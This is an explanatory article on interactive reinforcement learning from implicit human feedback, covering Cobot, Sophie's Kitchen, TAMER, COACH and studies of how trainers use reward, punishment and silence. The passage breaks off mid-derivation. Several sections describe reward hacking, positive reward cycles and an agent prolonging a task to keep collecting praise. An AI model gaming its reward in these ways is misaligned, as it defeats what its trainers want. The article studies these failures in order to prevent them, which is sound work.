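# Learning from Implicit Human Feedback in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

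## What implicit feedback means and how interactive reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Usually a programmer defines the reward in advance. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person's responses to the agent's behaviour replace or add to that reward. That person is called the trainer, whether or not they intend to teach anything.

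Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a household robot that learned its general skills elsewhere and must now learn the habits of one home. The owner of such a robot might watch it clean a shelf and, perhaps weekly, rate it from 1 to 5 in a phone app. Between ratings, the owner glances at the vase near the robot's elbow, grimaces when it picks the wrong cleaner for the wood, mutters something, says nothing about the next two shelves, and cleans the wood again by hand after the robot leaves. The rating is explicit feedback because the owner gives it to tell the robot how it is doing. The rest is implicit feedback, which is information about what a person wants that reaches the agent other than through a deliberate evaluation. The absence of an evaluation also counts as implicit feedback.

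### From a response to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning describes the robot's job in a small vocabulary. The state is the robot's situation at one moment, as its camera and sensors register it. An action is whatever it does next, from a motor command to picking up a cup. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$, and its return adds up the rewards along the way:

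$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

All of this presupposes that somebody can write the function $R$ down. For a household robot that is hard, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and a poorly written reward invites reward hacking, where the agent collects reward through a loophole without doing the job. The usual way out is a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a person would value an action or output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in current use mostly a way of training language models, developers fit the reward model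 to comparisons. A person sees two outputs, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and picks one, and the model assumes that the chance of picking the first is

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

If two outputs have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the first output's return is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

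A choice between two outputs arrives almost ready for use, whereas a grimace does not. Suppose the robot wipes the shelf with a wet cloth, the owner grimaces, and a camera records it. Metz and colleagues call any such raw record a measurement, $m$. A translation step, $\phi$, has to turn it into a target, which is the stretch of behaviour that the response refers to, and a feedback value:

$$\phi: m \to (\mathcal{T}, r_{fb})$$

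Credit assignment means working out which behavior the owner reacted to, such as the robot using a wet cloth or moving its elbow near the vase two seconds earlier. Grounding means working out what the reaction indicates about good and bad outcomes. The system then updates its reward model, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. Next time the robot takes a dry cloth, which gives the owner new behavior to react to.

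The translation step takes more work for some signals than for others. For a slider, $\phi$ copies the number. For a spoken comment, Metz and colleagues suggest a sentiment classifier, a program that scores words as −1, 0 or +1. For facial reactions, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) train a function they call a reaction mapping, which converts recorded human reactions into a task quantity such as reward (*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*).

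Even a plain −1 can be interpreted in more than one way. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two early systems that learned from trainers' button presses or similar signals. TAMER treats a response as an estimate of how good the action is in the long run, while COACH treats it as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than what the agent currently tends to do. Under COACH's interpretation, a trainer who stops praising a robot that now always uses the dry cloth still approves of the dry cloth, but using it is no longer an improvement on the robot's usual behaviour.

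Not every system turns the trainer's response into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020), a survey of social robots, distinguishes feedback that scores past actions from feedback that guides the choice of the next one. When a programmed reward already exists, the simplest method is to add the trainer's numerical score to it.

### Four uses of one phrase

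Researchers have attached the phrase "implicit feedback" to quite different kinds of evidence, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

In one line of work, "implicit feedback" means a trainer's silence after an action on which they could have given explicit feedback. Metz and colleagues note that a system may read this silence as agreement. That is risky because trainers use silence differently. Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that some trainers reward correct actions and ignore incorrect ones, so their silence suggests a mistake. Others mainly punish, so their silence suggests the action was correct. The survey also describes an experiment in which telling trainers how the agent would interpret silence changed what they meant by it.

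A second use of the term covers unintended reactions of the face, voice and body, such as scowling at a robot vacuum. Cui and colleagues define implicit human feedback as the evaluative signals that people naturally give off without aiming to communicate explicitly. A third use covers brain signals. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the feedback comes from electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses the term in the same way.

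The fourth use comes from information retrieval, the study of search and recommendation, where implicit feedback means the traces people leave while doing something else. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (Kelly and Teevan, 2003) lists reading time, saving, printing and selecting as the most studied. Work on language models has adopted this sense and broadened it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye behaviour, which is close to the original idea. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) applies the term to a user's next message, including praise such as "Great job!" and statements that the answer was wrong. Telling a chatbot that it made a mistake seems implicit only in that the user typed a sentence instead of using a rating button.

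### Intention and form

That last case points to an ambiguity in the word "implicit", which can describe either why a person does something or how directly the signal expresses a judgement. Metz and colleagues separate the two in a taxonomy of nine dimensions, drawn from a survey of 141 papers. They classify feedback by intent, as evaluative, instructive, descriptive or without communicative purpose, and by form, as explicit or implicit. They treat natural language as implicit, as does Li (2024) in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, but Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as explicit.

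Kaufmann and colleagues and Metz and colleagues disagree less than they seem to about whether speech is implicit feedback. For Kaufmann and colleagues, feedback is explicit if the person communicates in order to give it, and implicit if the person acts for some other purpose and reveals information as a side effect. A spoken complaint is therefore explicit. Metz and colleagues' verbal definition also depends on whether the feedback is deliberate, which would make the complaint explicit too. Their formula, however, treats feedback as explicit if the system can use the measurement directly and implicit if a statistical model must first interpret it. Speech is implicit only under this formula. Kaufmann and colleagues' scheme is not entirely consistent either, because they classify one system that learns from brain signals as critique, which they define as explicit.

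Poggi, Ansani and Cecconi observe that people sigh alone and in company, sometimes at somebody, with or without a deliberate communicative goal. An owner who sighs loudly when a robot reaches for a wet cloth again may want the robot or another person to hear. That sigh is meant as an evaluation, but it is as indirect as a sigh nobody was meant to hear, and the two may be indistinguishable in a microphone recording. Linguists would recognise the deliberate sigh as something like an implicature, a meaning the speaker intends without stating it. *Explicating "Implicit Interaction"* (Serim and Jacucci, 2019) lists this kind of unstated meaning among five senses of "implicit" in research on human-computer interaction, and it is the only one that presupposes an intention.

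When a person takes over a robot's controls, the signal is clear but may not be intended as teaching. If the owner grabs the robot's arm as it swings towards a vase, the robot's joints register exactly where the hand pushed, but the owner was probably trying to save the vase, with no thought of teaching. Kaufmann and colleagues class an emergency stop as implicit for this reason, while they treat interventions that correct the robot's movement as usually explicit and instructive. One grab can be both, because the owner's decision to step in is evidence against what the robot was doing, and the path along which the owner pushed the arm is evidence about what would have been better.

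People may act differently when they are teaching than when they are just doing a task. An owner who is teaching might exaggerate the detour around the vase, and a robot that took this literally would learn to stay much too far away. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Milli and Dragan on this difference, which also found that a robot can infer the reward better by assuming the person is not teaching, even when they are.

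The intention behind an action can also change while the action stays the same. Alan Dix, writing on *incidental interaction*, distinguishes knowing that an action has a side effect from doing it to cause that effect. A person walks into a room with a motion sensor and the lights come on. After a few days the person expects this, and one evening walks in just to turn on the lights. Similarly, an owner who learns that the robot watches faces can start to frown on purpose, and Cui and colleagues list such performed reactions among the risks of their method.

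Serim and Jacucci's own definition handles this fairly well. They call an interaction implicit when the appropriateness of the system's response does not depend on the person having acted in order to get it. Under this definition, "implicit" describes an input in relation to a particular effect. Bookmarking a page, for example, is explicit as a way of saving the page but implicit as evidence for a search engine about what the user likes.

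### The formal problem

To state the task of learning from implicit human feedback, Cui and colleagues start from the standard reinforcement learning problem and take away the programmed reward. The states, the actions and the discount factor stay as before, together with the probabilities of each starting state and each next state. Three new parts describe the human, $\mathcal{H}$. $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the person's reward function, which the agent never sees. $X^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the set of possible observations of the person: a frown, a nod, a blank face. The function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation, given the trajectory and $R^{\mathcal{H}}$, so that what the agent sees at any moment is a random draw, $x$:

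$$x \sim \Xi(\,\cdot \mid \tau, R^{\mathcal{H}})$$

The agent must maximise its return under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ on the strength of those observations alone.

An agent can do this by keeping a probability for each reward function it considers possible and updating by Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \tau, x) \propto \Xi(x \mid \tau, R)\, P(R)$$

Suppose a robot puts a mug on the shelf and assigns equal probability to the owner wanting mugs on the shelf or in the cupboard. The owner frowns 10% of the time when a mug goes to the right place and 40% of the time when it goes to the wrong one. A frown then raises the probability of the cupboard from 50% to 80%. The absence of a frown is weaker evidence, raising the probability of the shelf to 60%. If the owner smiles equally often in both cases, a smile changes neither probability. Cui and colleagues found something similar when they recorded people watching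 an agent whose score determined the viewers' pay. Smiles were common but did not track good or bad events.

The observations depend on what the agent does, so a robot that never tries the cupboard never learns how its owner would react. They also depend on which behaviour the trainer responds to. When a system asks for ratings, its designer knows how it chose the behaviour to be rated, but when people respond unprompted, the system has to infer how they choose what to respond to.

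The larger difficulty is that the agent does not know $\Xi$. An owner who wants mugs in the cupboard and frowns when displeased may react to a mug going on the shelf exactly as one who wants it there and frowns in concentration when things go well. The agent cannot tell these owners apart by watching them react, however often, without some assumption or outside information about how people react. One way to get this information is to pay people according to the agent's score, as Cui and colleagues did, because experimenters then have good reason to think they know what the observer wants. The formulation also holds $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ fixed over time but allows reactions to change with the person's expectations, so an owner who winced at the first broken glass may only shrug at the fifth.

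### Plentiful and ambiguous

Researchers accept these problems because explicit feedback demands effort from trainers, who tire and get bored. Akalin and Loutfi report that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Implicit signals continue throughout training. According to Oard and Kim's *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001), Stevens observed in 1993 that implicit feedback worked for tracking long-term interests in a system for filtering internet discussion groups, because it operates constantly without intruding.

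Implicit feedback is less accurate than explicit feedback. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Reading time is also ambiguous, since a page can stay on screen while its reader does something else. Kelly and Teevan summarise a study by Morita and Shinoda in which eight people read and rated every article in their newsgroups for six weeks, about 8,000 articles in all. The best rule the study found was to count an article as interesting if somebody spent more than 20 seconds on it. Reading time was a usable signal, since 70% of the articles the rule picked were interesting, but the rule caught only 30% of the interesting articles.

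Collecting more feedback can make up for some of the errors in reading it. If a detector reads a frown correctly only 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 readings is right about 98% of the time. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* provides similar evidence from experiments with brain signals. Adding decoded signals to a sparse task reward sped up the agent's learning for nearly all of the twelve participants, including some whose signals the software decoded with only moderate accuracy.

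More feedback from users with the same habits, however, does not correct errors that all lean the same way, and it increases confidence in the distorted result. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two such problems in data from chatbot users. First, the data contain no definite negatives, because a user who did not react may have disliked the answer or may just have moved on. Second, some answers are more likely than others to draw a reaction, whatever their quality.

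People giving implicit feedback don't have to rate anything, but they must be present for the system to observe. The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* takes implicit feedback as an input, so each round of training requires showing people new answers and recording their reactions again. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that the facial-reaction work needs a person in the loop throughout training. Cui and colleagues warn that the same technique could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent.

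## How people give feedback when they train an agent

When people train an agent with a reward button, each press gives the system a number. Researchers who gave people such a button and watched them use it found that they sometimes also pressed it to ask for the next action, encourage the agent, or compare what it had just done with its earlier behavior. A press is therefore explicit feedback that can also carry implicit information.

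### Cobot

In May 2000, a group at AT&T Labs let a whole chat community train one agent, a program called Cobot. The community was LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users talked and typed verbs to act out everything else. Typing "comfort buster", for example, showed the room one user comforting another. Cobot logged in like any other user and had until then only responded when somebody addressed it. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes how the group let it act unprompted. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions. It could start a topic in four ways, begin one of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game where everybody who shares a sentiment signs up to it), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or keep quiet.

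Users trained Cobot with two verbs, reward and punish. Isbell and colleagues also assigned smaller values to verbs that people already used on each other, such as hug for approval and spank for disapproval, and called these implicit feedback. Users had hugged and spanked Cobot long before it could learn from either. The system credited every response to Cobot's last unprompted action, so a user who hugged Cobot for answering a question might unknowingly reinforce an earlier remark about sports.

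Cobot learned separate preferences for each user and blended those of whoever was in the room. Its designers correctly expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training, and did not want them to decide how Cobot treated everyone else. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report that Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions over five months and that users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who responded, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. One user, M, responded to 594 actions.

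For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing actions nearly at random. For M, it learned to start a roll call 99% of the time. For another user, S, who responded to 69 actions, it chose remarks about the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When either of them entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person liked.

Yet the average reward Cobot received went down, which in ordinary reinforcement learning would mean the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. Users' preferences change, so a joke they once enjoyed may later annoy them. Satisfied users also stop giving feedback because they see no need to reward an agent that already does what they want. M and S both gave less feedback over the months, even though Cobot's policy for each of them matched what they had rewarded.

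The records don't show which explanation is right, since people may stop typing because they are bored with roll calls, content with them, or simply fatigued. The finding does rule out total reward as a measure of success here. Tuning Cobot to keep the total up would have worked against the people it had learned to please.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot's logs recorded the feedback people sent but little about what they meant by it. For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) brought 18 people into a laboratory, recorded every reward they gave and interviewed them afterwards. They had to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a penalty.

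Trainers could not tell Sophie what to do. They could drag the mouse up to send a reward of up to +1, or down for a punishment of as much as −1, and they earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie then baked alone. All but one succeeded. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action the estimate moves part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

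$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ was 0.3 and the discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.75. The important assumption for the trainers is that $r$ is about what Sophie has just done.

Many trainers instead used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. The interface let them click on an object while sending a reward, to show that the reward was about that object. The algorithm ignored these clicks, which were there to show the experimenters what people had in mind. For 8 of the 18 trainers, fewer than half of the rewards tied to an object concerned the one Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at a less ambiguous case. If Sophie is facing the shelf and the trainer rewards an empty bowl on it, the reward most naturally means "take the bowl", because Sophie has not yet done anything with the bowl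 that deserves praise. Fifteen of the 18 trainers sent rewards of this kind for the empty bowl or tray.

Such anticipatory rewards can reinforce the wrong action. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the trainer rewards the bowl to suggest picking it up. Q-learning instead raises the value of putting the eggs back. Some trainers noticed that their hints failed, and many who tried object rewards early on gave them up, telling the interviewer that the rewards did not seem to work.

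A second study by Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), also titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave trainers a way to give hints separately from rewards. They could point Sophie to an object as well as reward it, and learning improved on several measures. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper *Teachable robots*, this guidance reduced the number of actions Sophie needed to learn the task by 39%. Trainers also timed their guidance better when Sophie looked at the objects it was considering before it acted. Thomaz (2006) reports in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that they then gave more guidance when Sophie had many options and less when it had few.

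Trainers also gave mostly positive feedback, which made up 69.8% of their rewards on average. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so the agent's improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were encouraging Sophie as they would a child or a colleague, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. They also suggest that trainers may have stopped punishing Sophie because they thought it had no effect, since a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to punishment.

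One follow-up suggests that some of the earlier positive rewards were meant as encouragement, which trainers had no separate way to give. MacQuarrie reports that when trainers could direct a reward at Sophie itself, separately from the state of the kitchen, the numbers of positive and negative rewards evened out. If people had avoided punishment only because it seemed useless, a separate way to give encouragement should have made little difference.

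The other follow-up gave punishment a visible effect. Whenever a trainer sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, putting down what it had picked up or turning back. Someone who objects to an action usually wants it put right, so "bad" is also about what the agent should do next. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, also develops this idea. In an online test with 97 people, Thomaz found that the version with reversal had fewer failed attempts, both overall and before the first success. It may also have needed fewer actions, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The result supports reading punishment as a request to undo something, but it is weaker evidence about why people praise so much.

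Sophie's trainers gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and unlike with Cobot, the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline. They attribute the rise to what trainers could see. A Q-learning agent often shows little improvement until an attempt fails and it starts again, when it suddenly seems to have learned, and trainers who noticed this gave more feedback. The settings also differed in that Sophie's trainers were paid by result for a single session, while Cobot's users were passing through a chat room over five months. Feedback therefore doesn't always decline over time, and an agent's designer can't infer much from the rate alone.

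### TAMER

Sophie's designers kept a standard learning algorithm and added channels to it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, changed the algorithm. They wanted agents that could learn from anyone who knows the task, without the many costly trials that, as Knox and Stone point out, would be a problem in areas such as autonomous driving. Their framework, TAMER, treats the trainer's response as something to predict:

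1. The agent observes the state $s$. For each available action $a$ it computes $\hat{H}(s,a)$, a prediction of the response the trainer would give.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. The trainer rewards or punishes. The system assigns the response, $h$, to the action just taken, or spreads it over several recent actions if they come too fast for a person to judge singly.
4. The pairs of actions and responses become examples for ordinary supervised learning, which adjusts $\hat{H}$ to predict them better. Then the cycle starts again.

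In the simplest version, with one stored number for each action in each state, the adjustment is

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[h - \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

Unlike Sophie's rule, TAMER's rule has no term for the best next action, so it does not add up future reward. It is myopic, meaning that its discount factor is zero.

Considering only immediate reward usually works badly when the reward is programmed. A chess program rewarded only for winning would have no basis for choosing among opening moves. A human trainer's feedback, however, already takes the future into account. Someone who praises Sophie for picking up the bowl does so because they know it will be needed for the batter. If the agent also added predicted future praise, it would count the same future benefit twice. Because people usually respond within moments, the agent also only has to assign credit among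 a few recent actions instead of its whole history.

TAMER's drawback is that it depends on the trainer's foresight and attention. In their Tetris experiments, Knox and Stone gave people about ten minutes to practice and then about fifteen to train the agent. An early version learned to play decently within three games. But the trainer has to judge each placement, including those whose consequences appear only several pieces later. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) say that agents that look further ahead are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design. At the time, they still judged TAMER better than the best of these agents on many complex tasks.

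The original version of TAMER also assumes that feedback is about something the agent has done, but Sophie's trainers had shown that this is often false. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* keeps TAMER's learning method and adds two buttons for approving or disapproving of what the agent is about to do, so that this feedback isn't confused with feedback on past actions. The agent therefore has to show trainers what it intends to do.

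### Reward or comment

TAMER's short sight also protects it from too much praise. Suppose a trainer's responses are +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, roughly the proportion in Sophie's Kitchen, and suppose, to take the worst case, that this holds even while the agent dawdles. Each step then brings 0.4 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, dawdling forever is worth

$$0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.9^2 \times 0.4 + \dots = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.9} = 4$$

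An agent that maximises the sum of the trainer's responses will avoid finishing the task, because finishing brings one last response, worth at most 1, and ends the praise. TAMER does not create this incentive. If the trainer adds the same encouragement to every response in a given state, the predictions for all actions rise by the same amount, and the same action still ranks highest.

Sophie maximised a discounted sum of rewards, but 17 of 18 trainers still got it to bake the cake. They were watching closely and could punish the agent for repeating actions in a loop. The low discount factor probably also helped. At 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for about 6% of an immediate one, so the agent had little to gain from prolonging the task.

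A related failure can occur even when the trainer does not give too much praise overall. Suppose a trainer wants a robot to stay on a path, and gives −1 when it steps off and +2 as encouragement when it comes back. Each round trip earns +1, so a robot that maximises reward would keep stepping off and coming back. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

The cycle also provides a test of what people think they are doing when they give feedback. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments: Reinforcement or Communication?* (Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil, 2015) considers two models of the teacher. In the first, the teacher expects the learner to collect as much reward as possible, so the teacher must make sure the rewards around any loop add up to zero or less. In the second, the teacher uses reward to say "that was right" and punishment to say "that was wrong", so they can punish the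 learner for leaving the path and reward it for returning without considering the sum.

Ho and colleagues had people train a virtual animal in a task where the communication and reinforcement models predict different feedback, and people's responses fitted the communication model better. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites this work and Knox's doctoral thesis as evidence that agents often fall into positive cycles when they treat human feedback as ordinary reward. In such a cycle, each comment is accurate from the trainer's point of view, but the agent adds the comments up as reward.

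### COACH

If a response is a comment, its meaning depends on what the trainer compares the action with. TAMER assumes a fixed standard, so the same action in the same state should always get the same response. MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After every step, they moved a slider that ran from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" in the middle.

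The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance for all three rounds, so it was not really learning. In the first two rounds, some participants heard that their dog was bad at the task and watched it walk straight through the green squares. Others had an "alright" dog, which avoided the green squares but took a detour, and others had a good dog, which took the best route. In the last round, every dog took the "alright" route. The experimenters compared responses to the first step of that round, which was the same for everybody.

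| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised a step when it came from a dog that used to do worse, but disapproved of the same step from the other dogs. This is hard to explain if they judged every step by a fixed standard.

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves in a similar way. The advantage function measures how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do:

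$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from the start. In the household robot example, a dry cloth might lead to a return of 10, a damp cloth to 6 and a wet one to 0. While the robot nearly always uses the wet cloth, $V$ is close to 0, so the damp cloth has an advantage of about +6. Once the robot nearly always uses the dry cloth, $V$ is close to 10 and the damp cloth's advantage falls to about −4.

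MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback of this form reproduces three habits familiar from animal training. A trainer can praise a partial improvement and later punish the same behavior, as with the damp cloth. Trainers give larger rewards for larger improvements. They also praise an action less as it becomes routine, because its advantage falls to zero. On this account, M stopped rewarding roll calls because they had become routine.

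The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. An alright dog that takes its usual route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero and people should have left the slider near the middle. They moved it to −18.3 on average, at least as harsh as their rating of the good dog that had got worse. Perhaps they had already punished the same detour in two earlier rounds and were losing patience. Whatever the reason, people seem to compare the agent with both its past behavior and the goal, and the advantage function accounts for only part of this.

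COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, takes the comparison and uses it directly. In an actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy and $f$ for the trainer's feedback on the action just taken, the update is

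$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\, f$$

Changing the parameters in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ corrects for how often the agent takes the action. An action that the agent takes one time in ten has a tenth as many chances to receive feedback, so each response to it counts ten times as much.

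If $f$ equals the advantage, these steps on average increase the policy's expected return until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The same holds if the trainer adds any amount that depends on the state but not on the action, for example by being a little too encouraging to the same degree whatever the agent does. Because the action probabilities must sum to one, a bonus that is equal for every action cancels out on average in COACH's updates.

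MacGlashan and colleagues added an eligibility trace for robots that act many times a second, so that one button press can reinforce a stretch of behaviour. The trace is a running record of recent updates that fades at a chosen rate. They trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from a camera image every 33 milliseconds. An ordinary press of +1 or −1 used a trace that lost half its strength in under half a second. A press worth +4 used a trace that took nearly four minutes to fade by half, so it could reinforce almost everything the robot had recently done.

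COACH's long eligibility trace let the trainer use a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it a single feedback signal of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

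A robot trained with TAMER also lost behavior it had learned, because of how TAMER updates its predictions. In one scenario, the robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball. The trainer taught it this with a burst of rapid rewards, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. Suppose TAMER predicted a response of 5 for staying and 4 for driving. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying to 3, so driving now looks better even though the trainer meant to approve of staying. Under COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

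This comparison favours COACH, but the only trainer was one of its designers, who knew how each kind of press would work and deliberately gave diminishing praise. It does not show whether untrained people would do as well with COACH. An earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues, *How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), makes the evidence less clear. It compared trainers who believed the agent was learning from them with trainers who believed they were only criticising its performance, and the two groups gave feedback in much the same way.

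The two results can both be true. To mark an action as better than usual, a person only needs to remember what the agent did before, and someone criticising a recording can do that too. In the dog experiment, the instructions gave participants a baseline by telling them how good their dog was. Knox's result does weaken the idea that trainers deliberately withdraw praise because the agent has learned. If believing that the agent is learning makes little difference to how people give feedback, then some of the decline in feedback is more likely to come from habit, boredom or fatigue. The decline that COACH assumes would still be real, but its explanation for the decline would be partly wrong.

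COACH also requires the trainer to have a roughly correct idea of the agent's usual behaviour, because the advantage is defined relative to the agent's current policy. The trainer has to estimate that policy by watching the agent. Sophie's progress often didn't show until it started the recipe again, so a trainer could easily have been judging each step against an outdated policy.

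## What a trainer's silence says

When a trainer doesn't respond to an action, COACH leaves the policy unchanged, while some other systems record a reward of zero. A zero is hard to learn from. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) that an agent that gets 0 might keep the action, since 0 is better than −1, or drop it, since another action might have earned +1. The right choice depends on whether the trainer mainly rewards, as many dog trainers do, or mainly punishes.

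### Four training strategies

A training strategy is a trainer's habit of responding to correct and incorrect actions with reward, punishment or silence. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied which strategies people use by asking volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Trainers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when they thought it had learned the task or never would. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk later did the same task for a small payment, with a bonus if the agent learned well. Some trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

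Loftin and colleagues classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the agent's correct moves and whether the trainer responded to more than half of its incorrect ones.

| Strategy | Usual response to a correct move | Usual response to an incorrect move | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
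| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

The 105 volunteers completed 227 sessions. Training was reward-focused in 55% of these sessions, but in only 11% of those on Mechanical Turk. Recruitment probably explains much of the gap. Loftin and colleagues had looked for volunteers in dog-training communities, including a Facebook group devoted to positive reinforcement, and in the first of their two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers could earn a bonus, which gave them a reason to respond to everything.

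The agent's appearance mattered less than Loftin and colleagues had expected. Workers did not treat a dog significantly differently from a robot, or a snake from an arrow. When the dog yelped at each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% in the versions without such a signal. Loftin and colleagues conclude that the yelp influenced trainers, but their tests found no significant difference. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a possible trend towards more praise for a "cuter" robot. Extra praise could do harm, because in the same work a TAMER agent in a small grid game never achieved a return above −18 when two thirds of its feedback was positive.

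Punishment-focused trainers were rare in both groups, accounting for 10 of 746 sessions. These figures suggest that an agent with no other information about its trainer should treat silence as a mild sign of a mistake.

### How much an agent can learn from one silence

Loftin and colleagues describe a strategy with two silence rates. The rate $m_+$ is how often the trainer stays silent after an action they judge correct, and $m_-$ is how often they stay silent after one they judge incorrect. Trainers also misjudge some actions, and the model gives this a probability, $e$. A correct action can then meet with silence in two ways: the trainer sees that it is correct and says nothing, or mistakes it for an error and says nothing. Adding the two gives

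$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-e)\,m_+ + e\,m_-$$

and for an incorrect action

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = e\,m_+ + (1-e)\,m_-$$

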